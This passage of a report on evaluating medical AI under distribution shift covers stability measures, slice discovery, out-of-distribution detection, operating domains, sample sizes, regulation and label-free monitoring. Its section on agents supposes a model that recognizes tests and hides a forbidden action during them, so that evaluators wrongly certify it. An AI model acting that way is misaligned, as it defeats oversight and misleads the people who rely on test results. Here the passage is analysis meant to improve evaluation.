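Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, study stability, the smallest shift that pushes a model's error past a tolerable limit. One way to measure the size of that shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Stefani and colleagues used to compare test data with expected use:

stability = min { D(Q‖P) : error under Q ≥ limit }

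P is the original distribution and Q the shifted one. For a model with 5% error and a limit of 20%, the smallest such shift makes every misclassified case four times as common and every other case slightly rarer. Its divergence is

0.20 ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.95) ≈ 0.14

This number is hard to relate to any change at a hospital. If the share of women among patients rose from 50% to 76%, the divergence would also be about 0.14, but the error rate would not change if the model were equally accurate for men and women. The calculation also allows a shift that selects exactly the cases the model gets wrong, which no real change in patients would do.

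Suppose instead that only the proportions of outpatients, general-ward patients and intensive-care patients can change. To raise the error rate from 5% to 20%, the share of intensive-care patients would have to rise from 10% to about 81%. The divergence is 1.39, about ten times as large, for the same model and the same limit. A manager can judge whether 81% is realistic, and would probably say that it could be for a specialist unit but is not for a general hospital.

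Namkoong and colleagues show that stability against large losses is also harder to estimate. It depends on rare cases with high losses, and a test set may contain only a few of them.

Causal restrictions make the search more realistic. The evaluator describes how the data arise, chooses one mechanism that might change, and holds the others fixed. Suppose a patient's illness affects their ward, the ward affects which scanner the staff use, and both the illness and the scanner affect the image. The evaluator could then ask how much more widely staff would have to use portable scanners before the error rate reached 20%, if the patients stayed the same.

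The effect of a shift on a model's error rate depends on what causes the errors. Suppose a model misreads 24% of X-rays from intensive care and 5% of X-rays overall, and staff use portable scanners for all intensive-care patients and nobody else. If the scanner causes the higher error rate, using portable scanners throughout the hospital could raise the overall rate to about 24%. If the tubes and wires on very ill patients cause it, the overall rate would stay at 5%. The original data fit both explanations, so the evaluator needs outside evidence, such as X-rays of the same patients on both kinds of scanner. Restricting the search to shifts that fit an assumed causal structure makes the result easier to interpret, but the result will be misleading if the assumption is wrong.

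### Weak groups that nobody has recorded

The patients on whom a model performs poorly may not share any attribute in a hospital's records. Jarvis, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. OODSelect revealed this by selecting images without using recorded attributes.

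Automatic slice discovery looks for groups of similar inputs on which a model often fails. A typical method uses a pretrained network to convert each labelled test image into an embedding, then groups images that have similar embeddings and similar errors. A person or a language model examines the groups with the highest error rates and describes what their images have in common. For example, one group might contain 120 X-rays, most of them showing a pacemaker, on which the model has an error rate of 30%.

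Researchers can validate a method like this by planting a weakness. They could train a model on data in which almost no pacemaker patient has pneumonia, so that it learns to miss the disease in these patients. They would then check whether the method puts the missed cases in its top group. Success would show that the method can find one type of weakness, though real ones may be less clear-cut. The evaluator should also test the group's description by collecting new X-rays with pacemakers and measuring the error rate on them. If the rate is no higher than usual, the group either arose by chance or was described wrongly.

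### Why unfamiliar inputs are not the same as risky ones

Another way to draw a map is to mark the inputs that resemble the training data as safe. Environmental scientists do this when they predict, say, soil carbon across a country from a few hundred field samples. They call the region where the model should work its "area of applicability". For each location, they calculate the distance to the most similar sample in variables such as rainfall and elevation, weighted by their importance to the model. A location is outside the area if it is less similar to the samples than held-out samples were in cross-validation. They can check the boundary by holding out whole regions and comparing the model's errors inside and outside the area.

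That check is essential, because distance is useful only if errors increase with it. Such a relationship is more plausible for distance measured on a few well-chosen environmental variables than on the features inside an image classifier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes two common kinds of detector for unfamiliar inputs because neither directly measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. One kind measures how far the input's features are from those of the training data, and the other measures how uncertain the model is about which label to assign.

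A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as a dog, because it learned only the features that separate cats from dogs. In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was tested on whether the distance between features could be used to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely above guessing, because training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. In larger networks trained on ImageNet, using only the most informative features raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average. However, the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse, so choosing the right features requires knowing what the new images will look like.

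Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not identify the inputs on which a model is reliable. A model can easily classify sharper images from a new scanner, and it can make errors on familiar-looking X-rays when the diagnostic standard changes.

In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues address part of the problem by trying to identify the type of shift. They found that existing detectors gave similar scores to very different kinds of unfamiliar image, such as altered photographs and new classes, and proved that a single score cannot distinguish every pair of distributions. Their method, DISC, adds noise to an image, uses a generative model to remove it, and records several measures of similarity along the way. They report that these measures can identify the type of shift as well as detect it. This could help an evaluator decide whether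 to clean an image, discard it or label it for training, but DISC does not estimate whether the classifier's answer is right. It also covers only covariate shift and new classes, not changes such as a new diagnostic standard.

### Large errors on a few language-model agents

Testing language-model agents on long programming tasks is expensive, so some evaluators use a separate model to read the first steps of each run and predict whether it will succeed. If the predictor is confident enough, they stop the run early and record the prediction. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tests whether this confidence can be trusted for agents the predictor has never seen.

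The audit used 4,989 runs by ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents at a time, tested it on the tenth, and stopped a run when the predictor was at least 95% confident. Across the pooled runs that it predicted would succeed, its average confidence was 96.6% and the success rate was 94.6%, a gap of about 2 points.

The gap was 18.6 points for one agent, GPT-5 mini, and about 0.2 points for the other nine together, so GPT-5 mini accounts for nearly all of the pooled gap. The predictor classified 235 of GPT-5 mini's runs as successful, but only 78% of them were. Someone who used the pooled result to justify early stopping would have recorded 51 of this agent's failures as successes.

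Predictions of failure had a larger pooled gap of 10.6 points, which fell to 4.2 after Cao corrected for differences in how often the agents succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 still had a gap of 10.5 points, based on only 41 decisions. Both agents' gaps persisted when Cao changed which other agents were in the training data and which tasks were in the test.

Most agents did not have large gaps. When Cao scored pairs of unseen agents with the same predictor, the median difference between their corrected gaps was 1.8 points for predicted successes and 3.9 for predicted failures, both below the 5-point threshold set in advance as evidence of a general problem. A second benchmark, TerminalBench, did not confirm the two large gaps. The predictor's confidence was never high enough there to classify a GPT-5 mini run as successful, and the estimated gap for Claude Opus 4.6 was 6.2 points, with an interval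 from −10.9 to 25.6. The audit is good evidence that a pooled figure can hide a large error, but not that these two agents would have similarly large gaps elsewhere. It tested the separate predictor's confidence, not the agents' confidence in their own work.

### Testing the map on a later deployment

A map of risky regions is useful to a hospital only if it predicts failures on data collected after the evaluator made it. There is little evidence that such maps do this. Adding English proficiency helped in Puerto Rico but not in South Dakota, and the two agents' large gaps were not confirmed on a second benchmark. A region can fail to predict failures on new data because it arose by chance, because the new place differs in another way, or because the supplier has since updated the model.

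Researchers could test this. Before a supplier installs the pneumonia system at ten more hospitals, the researchers would write down the risky region as a rule that staff can apply without knowing the diagnosis, such as "intensive-care patients and general-ward patients over 75". They would also publish the error rates they expect inside and outside that region. After installation, radiologists at each hospital would check 200 random X-rays from inside the region and 200 from outside it, without knowing which group an X-ray came from or what the system had predicted.

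In the earlier example, the model's error rate is 15% on the worst fifth of patients and 2.5% on the rest, so the region made up of that worst fifth contains 60% of all errors. If these rates held at a new hospital, the error rates in the two samples would differ by 12.5 points, give or take about 5. If the region contained only about 20% of the errors there, it would be no better at locating errors than a random fifth of the patients.

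The map would also have to beat simpler alternatives of the same size, such as the fifth of X-rays on which the model is least confident, or the fifth that a radiologist would expect to be hardest. The comparison should include hospitals with a different diagnostic standard, since concept shift can cause errors on X-rays that looked safe. The error rate outside the flagged region matters most, because staff are least likely to check those X-rays. If it rose from 2.5% to 10% at several hospitals, the map would have failed as a guide to safe use, even if the rate inside the region was still higher.

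## Deciding where a model may be deployed

Even with a reliable map of risky regions, staff need a rule they can follow. For each group of patients, the Guangzhou hospital has three options. Under full use, radiologists read only the X-rays that the pneumonia system flags. Under use with review, a radiologist reads every X-ray with the system's result on the screen. Under no use, radiologists work without the system. The most dangerous error under full use is failing to flag an X-ray that shows pneumonia, because no radiologist will read it.

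### Writing the operating domain

An operating domain is the written conditions of use for which a model's performance is claimed. For the pneumonia system, it might begin like this:

- Patients: outpatients aged 18 or over
- Images: frontal X-rays of standing patients, taken on the hospital's two fixed scanners with their current settings
- Diagnosis: pneumonia as the hospital's own radiologists now define it
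- Use: radiologists read every flagged X-ray and a random sample of the cleared ones
- Model: the version that the hospital tested
- Everything else: a radiologist reads the X-ray without the system

Staff or software must be able to check the conditions on patients and images before anyone knows the diagnosis. For example, they can check whether an X-ray was "taken on scanner 2", but not whether it is "similar to the training data". The diagnosis line is included because of concept shift.

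### How many X-rays a safety claim needs

Suppose the hospital will allow full use only if fewer than 1% of cleared X-rays show pneumonia. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, this chance falls just below 5% at n = 299. So if radiologists check 299 cleared X-rays and find no pneumonia, the hospital can claim a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Allowing one missed case raises the required number to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. The hospital should fix the number in advance, since adding X-rays until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation.

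A result for outpatients is not evidence about intensive care, so each region needs its own sample, and ten regions need about 3,000 cleared X-rays in total. Even then, each claim has a 5% risk of error. To be 95% confident that all ten are true, the hospital would need about 530 cleared X-rays per region, or 5,300 in total.

A good model can easily fail such a strict test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of reading 299 X-rays without a miss. With 1,000 X-rays, the hospital could allow four misses, and the model's chance of passing would rise to 44%.

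The tests also have to be independent. A model that misreads one X-ray of a patient is more likely to misread the others, so 300 X-rays, three from each of 100 patients, may be worth only about 150 independent tests.

The claim covers only the distribution that the hospital sampled. As with the earlier mix of outpatients and inpatients, a change in proportions alone could raise the failure rate above 1%, for example if the hospital made more use of a scanner on which the system often fails.

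### From error limits to a decision

The hospital can compare the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate with the highest rate it tolerates, which might be 1% for full use and 5% for use with review. It can tolerate a higher rate with review because a radiologist also reads the X-ray, but it still needs a maximum because a wrong "clear" on the screen may influence the radiologist.

| Region | Cleared X-rays checked | Pneumonia missed | Upper limit | Decision |
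|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult outpatients, fixed scanner | 600 | 1 | 0.8% | Use |
| Adults on general wards, fixed scanner | 300 | 4 | 3.0% | Use with review |
| Intensive care, portable scanner | 100 | 12 | 19% | No use |
| Children | 0 | – | None | No use |

The last two rows lead to the same decision for different reasons. The system has done badly in intensive care, so the supplier would have to improve it. Nobody knows how well it works on children, but a few hundred labelled X-rays would be enough to find out. On the general wards, more labels alone would probably not justify full use, because the measured rate of 1.3% is above the limit.

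A limit on the percentage of cleared X-rays that are missed cases can be too lenient where the disease is rare. If 1 patient in 200 has pneumonia, a system that cleared everyone would have a failure rate of only 0.5%. Among 1,000 outpatients with 50 cases of pneumonia, a system that cleared 850 X-rays could miss eight cases and stay under a 1% limit. The hospital should therefore also set a minimum sensitivity.

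### Letting the model abstain

The hospital can send individual X-rays to a radiologist when the system's confidence is low, instead of excluding a whole region. It uses labelled data to choose a confidence threshold at which the error rate on the remaining X-rays is acceptable.

A shift can make that error rate far higher. The earlier confidence threshold example had 1,000 X-rays in each of three settings. If the system abstained below the threshold, the results would be as follows.

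| | Beijing and Shanghai | Guangzhou, milder case | Guangzhou, misleading shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 10% | 24% | 24% |
| Error rate on answered X-rays | 4.4% | 13.2% | 39.5% |

The rise in abstentions is a useful warning, and it also more than doubles the number of X-rays radiologists have to read. But the abstention rate is the same in both Guangzhou cases, so the hospital cannot use it to determine whether the remaining answers are wrong 13% or 39% of the time.

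Conformal prediction adds a formal guarantee. The evaluator uses labelled calibration data to find a threshold that the model's probability for the correct label meets or exceeds in about 90% of cases. For each new X-ray, the system lists every label whose probability is at least that threshold. If the new X-rays come from the same distribution as the calibration data, the list will contain the correct label at least 90% of the time. When the list contains both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", the system is in effect abstaining.

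A list with both labels is always right, so if half the X-rays get both, the system can be wrong on 20% of the others and still meet the 90% guarantee. Under a shift, the 90% can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. At a distance of 0.3, the guarantee is 60%. Reweighting the calibration data can restore the 90% guarantee under pure covariate shift, but not if the diagnostic standard has changed.

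### What regulators ask for

A supplier to a hospital in Guangzhou has to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it also sells in the United States, though the FDA has no authority over the hospital. The FDA's most developed rules on retesting concern changes to the software. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it first applies to market a device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed updates without a new application for each one, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains.

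The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts for such a plan. A description lists each planned change. A protocol describes the data, retraining, tests and update procedure, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. The 2025 edition, now in force, keeps these parts.

Much of the evidence in the protocol is also used in OOD evaluation. Under the 2024 text, manufacturers should keep test data separate from development and ensure that it represents the intended patients and settings, including differences in age, sex, race and disease severity. They should also explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that measured performance reflects current patients and the current standard of care. If a manufacturer wants to adapt the system differently at each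 hospital, it should specify which local conditions justify a change.

The plan has to keep the device within its intended use, and in general within its approved indications too. Applied to the pneumonia system, the FDA's examples suggest these answers:

| Planned change | Could the plan include it? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on more X-rays from the same kinds of patient and scanner | Probably |
| Accept X-rays from another make of scanner | Possibly, as a new source of the same kind of input |
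| Add a claim for patients over 65, who were already in the approved population | Possibly, with enough new data on them |
| Extend the system from adults to children | Probably not, because the approved population would change |

The guidance is nonbinding, but the plans have a legal basis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to an approved device needs no supplementary application if it follows the device's plan and the device remains safe and effective.

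These plans do not cover a common problem, in which the hospital changes while the software stays the same. The FDA addressed this in a separate draft in January 2025, which warned that performance can degrade after deployment and advised manufacturers in general to have a monitoring plan (HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). The draft was still not final in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the next fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

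The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts from the operating conditions and wants evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. Its account of its approach to AI lists requirements, verification and validation, robustness tests, performance monitoring and configuration control (tracking exactly which version is in use).

EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of its machine-learning component. For the hospital, the first might include "outpatients at the main site", and the second would describe the model's inputs, such as standing frontal images from two scanners at a given resolution. Someone has to show that all images taken within the first domain fall within the second. If a few outpatients in wheelchairs have their X-rays taken sitting down, those images fall outside it.

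This connection is difficult to make in practice. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, criticizes EASA for giving developers only limited guidance on how to define the two domains and trace one to the other. EASA's detailed specifications are a proposal, which it put out for comment in 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act.

### Testing again at every site

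A model that passes a test at one new hospital can still do harm at the next. Jarvis describes a study of chest X-ray models in which those that diagnosed better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, an enlarged heart or an enlarged central chest. These were research models, not products in use.

Some medical researchers therefore propose replacing external validation, in which a developer tests a model once at another site, with recurring local validation. Every hospital would test the model on its own patients before using it, and again at set intervals and after any important change. The case for repeating the test is strong, since the AUC of the COVID-19 classifier described earlier fell by 0.09 at a single institution as the pandemic went on.

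The main objection to local validation is the amount of labeling it requires. The decision table above took 1,000 readings for three regions, and a small clinic may not have a radiologist to spare. External tests are also an easy way to reject weak models before any hospital labels its own data. It seems best to keep external validation as a filter and to require local validation before permitting use of the system. Stanford HAI reports a related recommendation against selecting models with evaluations that do not reflect the intended deployment, because this can reinforce reliance on shortcuts.

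The repeat tests can be smaller than the original if they only need to catch large changes. Suppose radiologists read 100 random cleared outpatient X-rays each month, and the hospital suspends full use if they find two or more missed cases. If the failure rate has risen from 0.3% to 3%, a single month's sample has an 80% chance of triggering a suspension. If nothing has changed, the chance is about 4% a month, so the hospital has about a 36% chance of at least one needless suspension in a year. A rise to 1% would often go unnoticed for months, so the hospital needs to pool several months of results to detect it.

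### Monitoring without labels

Monthly readings leave gaps, and some outcomes take weeks to become known. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues address this problem with an alarm called D3M, which needs neither labels nor the original training data once the model is in use. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe three steps:

1. Train the network with a last layer that gives a range of plausible scores for each diagnosis. The average over this range is the model's ordinary prediction.
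2. Draw a batch of, say, 50 held-out X-rays from the original hospitals. Sample many alternative sets of predictions from the last layer, and record the highest share of the batch on which any set disagrees with the ordinary predictions. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Calculate the same number for 50 new X-rays. Raise an alarm if it falls within the top share α of the original values.

Suppose α = 10% and the top tenth of the original batches have disagreement of 16% or more. A new batch with 24% disagreement would then trigger the alarm. The idea is that models that fit the old data equally well will disagree more on inputs where the old data do not determine the answer.

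Nguyen and colleagues prove two results for an idealized version that can search all the alternative models. If a shift does not increase the possible disagreement, the false alarm rate is at most

α + (1 − α) · O(e^(−nε₀² + d))

where n is the number of training examples, ε₀ is a safety margin, d measures the complexity of the class of models, and O means "up to a constant factor". If a shift does increase the maximum disagreement, the alarm detects it with probability close to 1 − β, given enough training data and a number of new inputs roughly proportional to

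(d_p + ln(1/β)) / (ξ − 2ε_f)²

Here ε_f is the model's original error rate, ξ is the largest increase in disagreement between the model and any alternative that fits the old data well, and d_p is the complexity of that set of alternatives. If ξ is 40%, reducing the model's error rate from 10% to 5% cuts the required number by more than half.

The proofs assume two classes and a shift that changes which inputs occur but not how they are labelled, so the guarantee doesn't cover a new diagnostic standard. The false-alarm result is informative only for fairly simple models. With 100,000 training examples and a margin of 0.05, nε₀² is 250, so the model's complexity d must be below 250, and large neural networks usually far exceed that.

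A rise in disagreement also may not mean that accuracy has fallen. Under the assumptions, if accuracy really falls, some well-fitting alternative disagrees more with the model. To prove the converse, Nguyen and colleagues require disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ bounds the total variation distance between the old and new inputs and ε is a small error. But the disagreement between two fixed classifiers cannot rise by more than κ, so no real shift meets this condition. The guarantee against false alarms therefore covers shifts that leave disagreement unchanged, but some shifts that leave accuracy unchanged could still set off the alarm.

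Detection can also fail when the alternatives already disagree a lot on the original data. The detection rate then barely exceeds the false alarm rate, however many inputs arrive. A more accurate original model makes this less likely.

In the experiments, α was 10% and accuracy was known to have fallen. The table compares how often D3M raised an alarm with how often Detectron did. Detectron is an earlier method that needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring.

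| Data | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 20 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records, other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10.1, repeated data collection | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% |

D3M worked well on the tissue slides but was much less reliable on the heart records, where its detection rate with 50 inputs had a standard deviation of 33 points over ten runs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it is noisier than other methods and needs careful tuning.

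They also monitored a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later half-year periods, and D3M seldom raised a false alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18–52 and added older patients to the test data, performance clearly fell and D3M detected the drop. Every competing method also detected it, so the scarcity of false alarms in the first test is more useful evidence for D3M.

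The Guangzhou hospital can use an alarm of this kind to decide when to label a sample early. With α = 10% and weekly checks, it should expect about five false alarms a year even if nothing changes. The hospital should keep the monthly readings even when no alarm goes off, because the alarm cannot detect a new diagnostic standard.

### Agents and the gap between tests and use

A language-model agent carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a records system. Suppose the hospital wants one to arrange follow-up appointments. Patients can phrase requests in endless ways, and each action changes what the agent sees next, so nobody can list all the inputs. Errors also accumulate over steps, so an agent that makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of steps will make at least one in about 10% of 100-step tasks.

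The hospital can still use the operating domain to limit what the agent may do. It could let the agent read the appointment calendar and propose times, require a person to confirm each booking, and block access to prescriptions. Software can enforce these conditions even when a request is completely new.

A harder problem is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently in it. The tests are then out-of-distribution relative to real use, and running more of them does not help. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in 2% of real tasks but recognizes 90% of tests and never takes the action when it recognizes one. Its failure rate in tests would be 0.2%, so it would have a 55% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. The evaluator would then claim a failure rate below 1%, although the true rate in real use is 2%.

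Evaluators can narrow the gap by building tests from real usage, as OpenAI did in work published in late 2025. The evaluator takes past conversations that privacy rules allow it to use, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's final reply and has the new model write its own. Reviewers or another model then check the new replies for harmful behaviour. Real conversations give the model fewer signs that it is being tested than invented ones do, and their topics appear roughly as often as they do in actual use.

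Testing a new model on old conversations has limits even if the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. The earlier part of each conversation contains the old model's answers, and users might have reacted differently to the new model's. To test an agent, the evaluator would also have to simulate its tools, and an unrealistic response from a simulated records system could reveal the test. Old conversations also lack the requests that people will make only once a more capable model exists.

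An evaluator who simply counts failures would have to replay about 30,000 conversations without seeing one to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed a method that needs fewer conversations. For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model will produce the bad behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. They then examine how quickly the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases, and extrapolate to larger numbers of requests.

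For example, suppose 1 request in 10 has a failure probability above 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 100 has a probability above 1 in 100,000, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of a million requests will have a failure probability of about 10%. Yet an evaluator who ran each of 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly see no failures.

The method reduces the number of tests needed, but its forecast depends on the pattern continuing and on future requests coming from the same distribution as the test requests. A new kind of misuse could have a much higher failure rate. If the model detects the test requests and behaves better on them, all the probabilities used to estimate the trend will be too low.

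In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices, which Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) summarizes. Because exhaustive testing of these devices may be impractical, the agency is considering an assessment modelled on how clinicians qualify. Benchmarks would cover clinical knowledge, safety, communication and generalization, with additional tests for agents that carry out several steps on their own. The devices' performance would then be confirmed clinically under realistic conditions.

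The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmarks and clinicians' review of sampled outputs. This would suit open-ended systems if the monitoring happens and someone can withdraw the system quickly. The review of real outputs matters more, because repeating the same benchmark would not be enough for a model that recognizes it. These ideas are at an early stage, and National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper sets no requirements.

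### Whether a declared domain gives false assurance

A critic could argue that writing down an operating domain makes a hospital less safe. Staff may stop checking results inside the boundary, even though it accounts only for factors that somebody thought of. A supplier can choose conditions that make its model's accuracy look high. The written boundary may also not match what happens on the wards.

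This last problem can be serious even when leaks are rare. Suppose 6% of the X-rays that the system processes come from outside the domain because staff entered the wrong ward. If the system fails on 0.5% of X-rays from inside the domain and 12% of those from outside, its overall failure rate is about 1.2%, which is above the hospital's limit. About three-fifths of the failures come from the 6% outside the domain.

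But nobody can check an undeclared domain. The supplier can dismiss each failure as an unusual case, and the hospital cannot tell which patients its test results cover. Declaring the domain gives the hospital the boundary it needs for the calculation above, so it can count how many X-rays fall outside the conditions and how often the system fails inside them.

The reply is stronger, but it depends on someone sampling the cleared X-rays and counting the errors. Without that, the critic's concern would be justified. The hospital should also report how much of its work the declared domain covers, since a supplier could get an excellent error rate by excluding most patients. Finding out whether declared domains reduce harm in practice would require comparing hospitals.

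### What a practical tool would have to output

A tool for these decisions should produce more than a score. For one region, its output might be:

> The model may be used for adult outpatients X-rayed on fixed scanners. In a random sample of 600 X-rays that the model cleared, 1 showed pneumonia, so we can be 95% confident that at most 0.8% of the X-rays it clears show pneumonia. The model should be retested within six months, or immediately if the scanner, software or diagnostic standard changes.

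When the tool rejects a region, it should report whether the evidence is bad or missing, and how many labels would be needed to reconsider. For each new X-ray, it should show which region applies and whether any condition is unmet. By default, it should send X-rays that fit no region to a radiologist.

Researchers could validate the tool at 20 hospitals with five regions each. Before the system went into use, they would use the tool to accept or reject each region and publish the tool's error limits. Over the following year, radiologists would read large random samples from all 100 regions without seeing the system's results. In rejected regions, the system would run in the background without affecting care, so that researchers could check whether the rejections were right.

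If patients and practices stayed the same, about 95 or more of the 100 limits should be at or above the true failure rate. The share could be lower among the approved regions, because a region is more likely to be approved if its sample happens to contain few failures. Researchers should report both shares and include hospitals where patients or practices changed, because the tool has to work there too.

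The tool's decisions should also beat a simpler policy, such as approving only the kinds of patient and scanner that were common in the training data. Researchers could randomly assign half the hospitals to each and compare missed pneumonia cases per 1,000 patients and the hours radiologists spent reading. The tool would be worth adopting if it reduced missed cases for the same reading time, or saved time without increasing missed cases.
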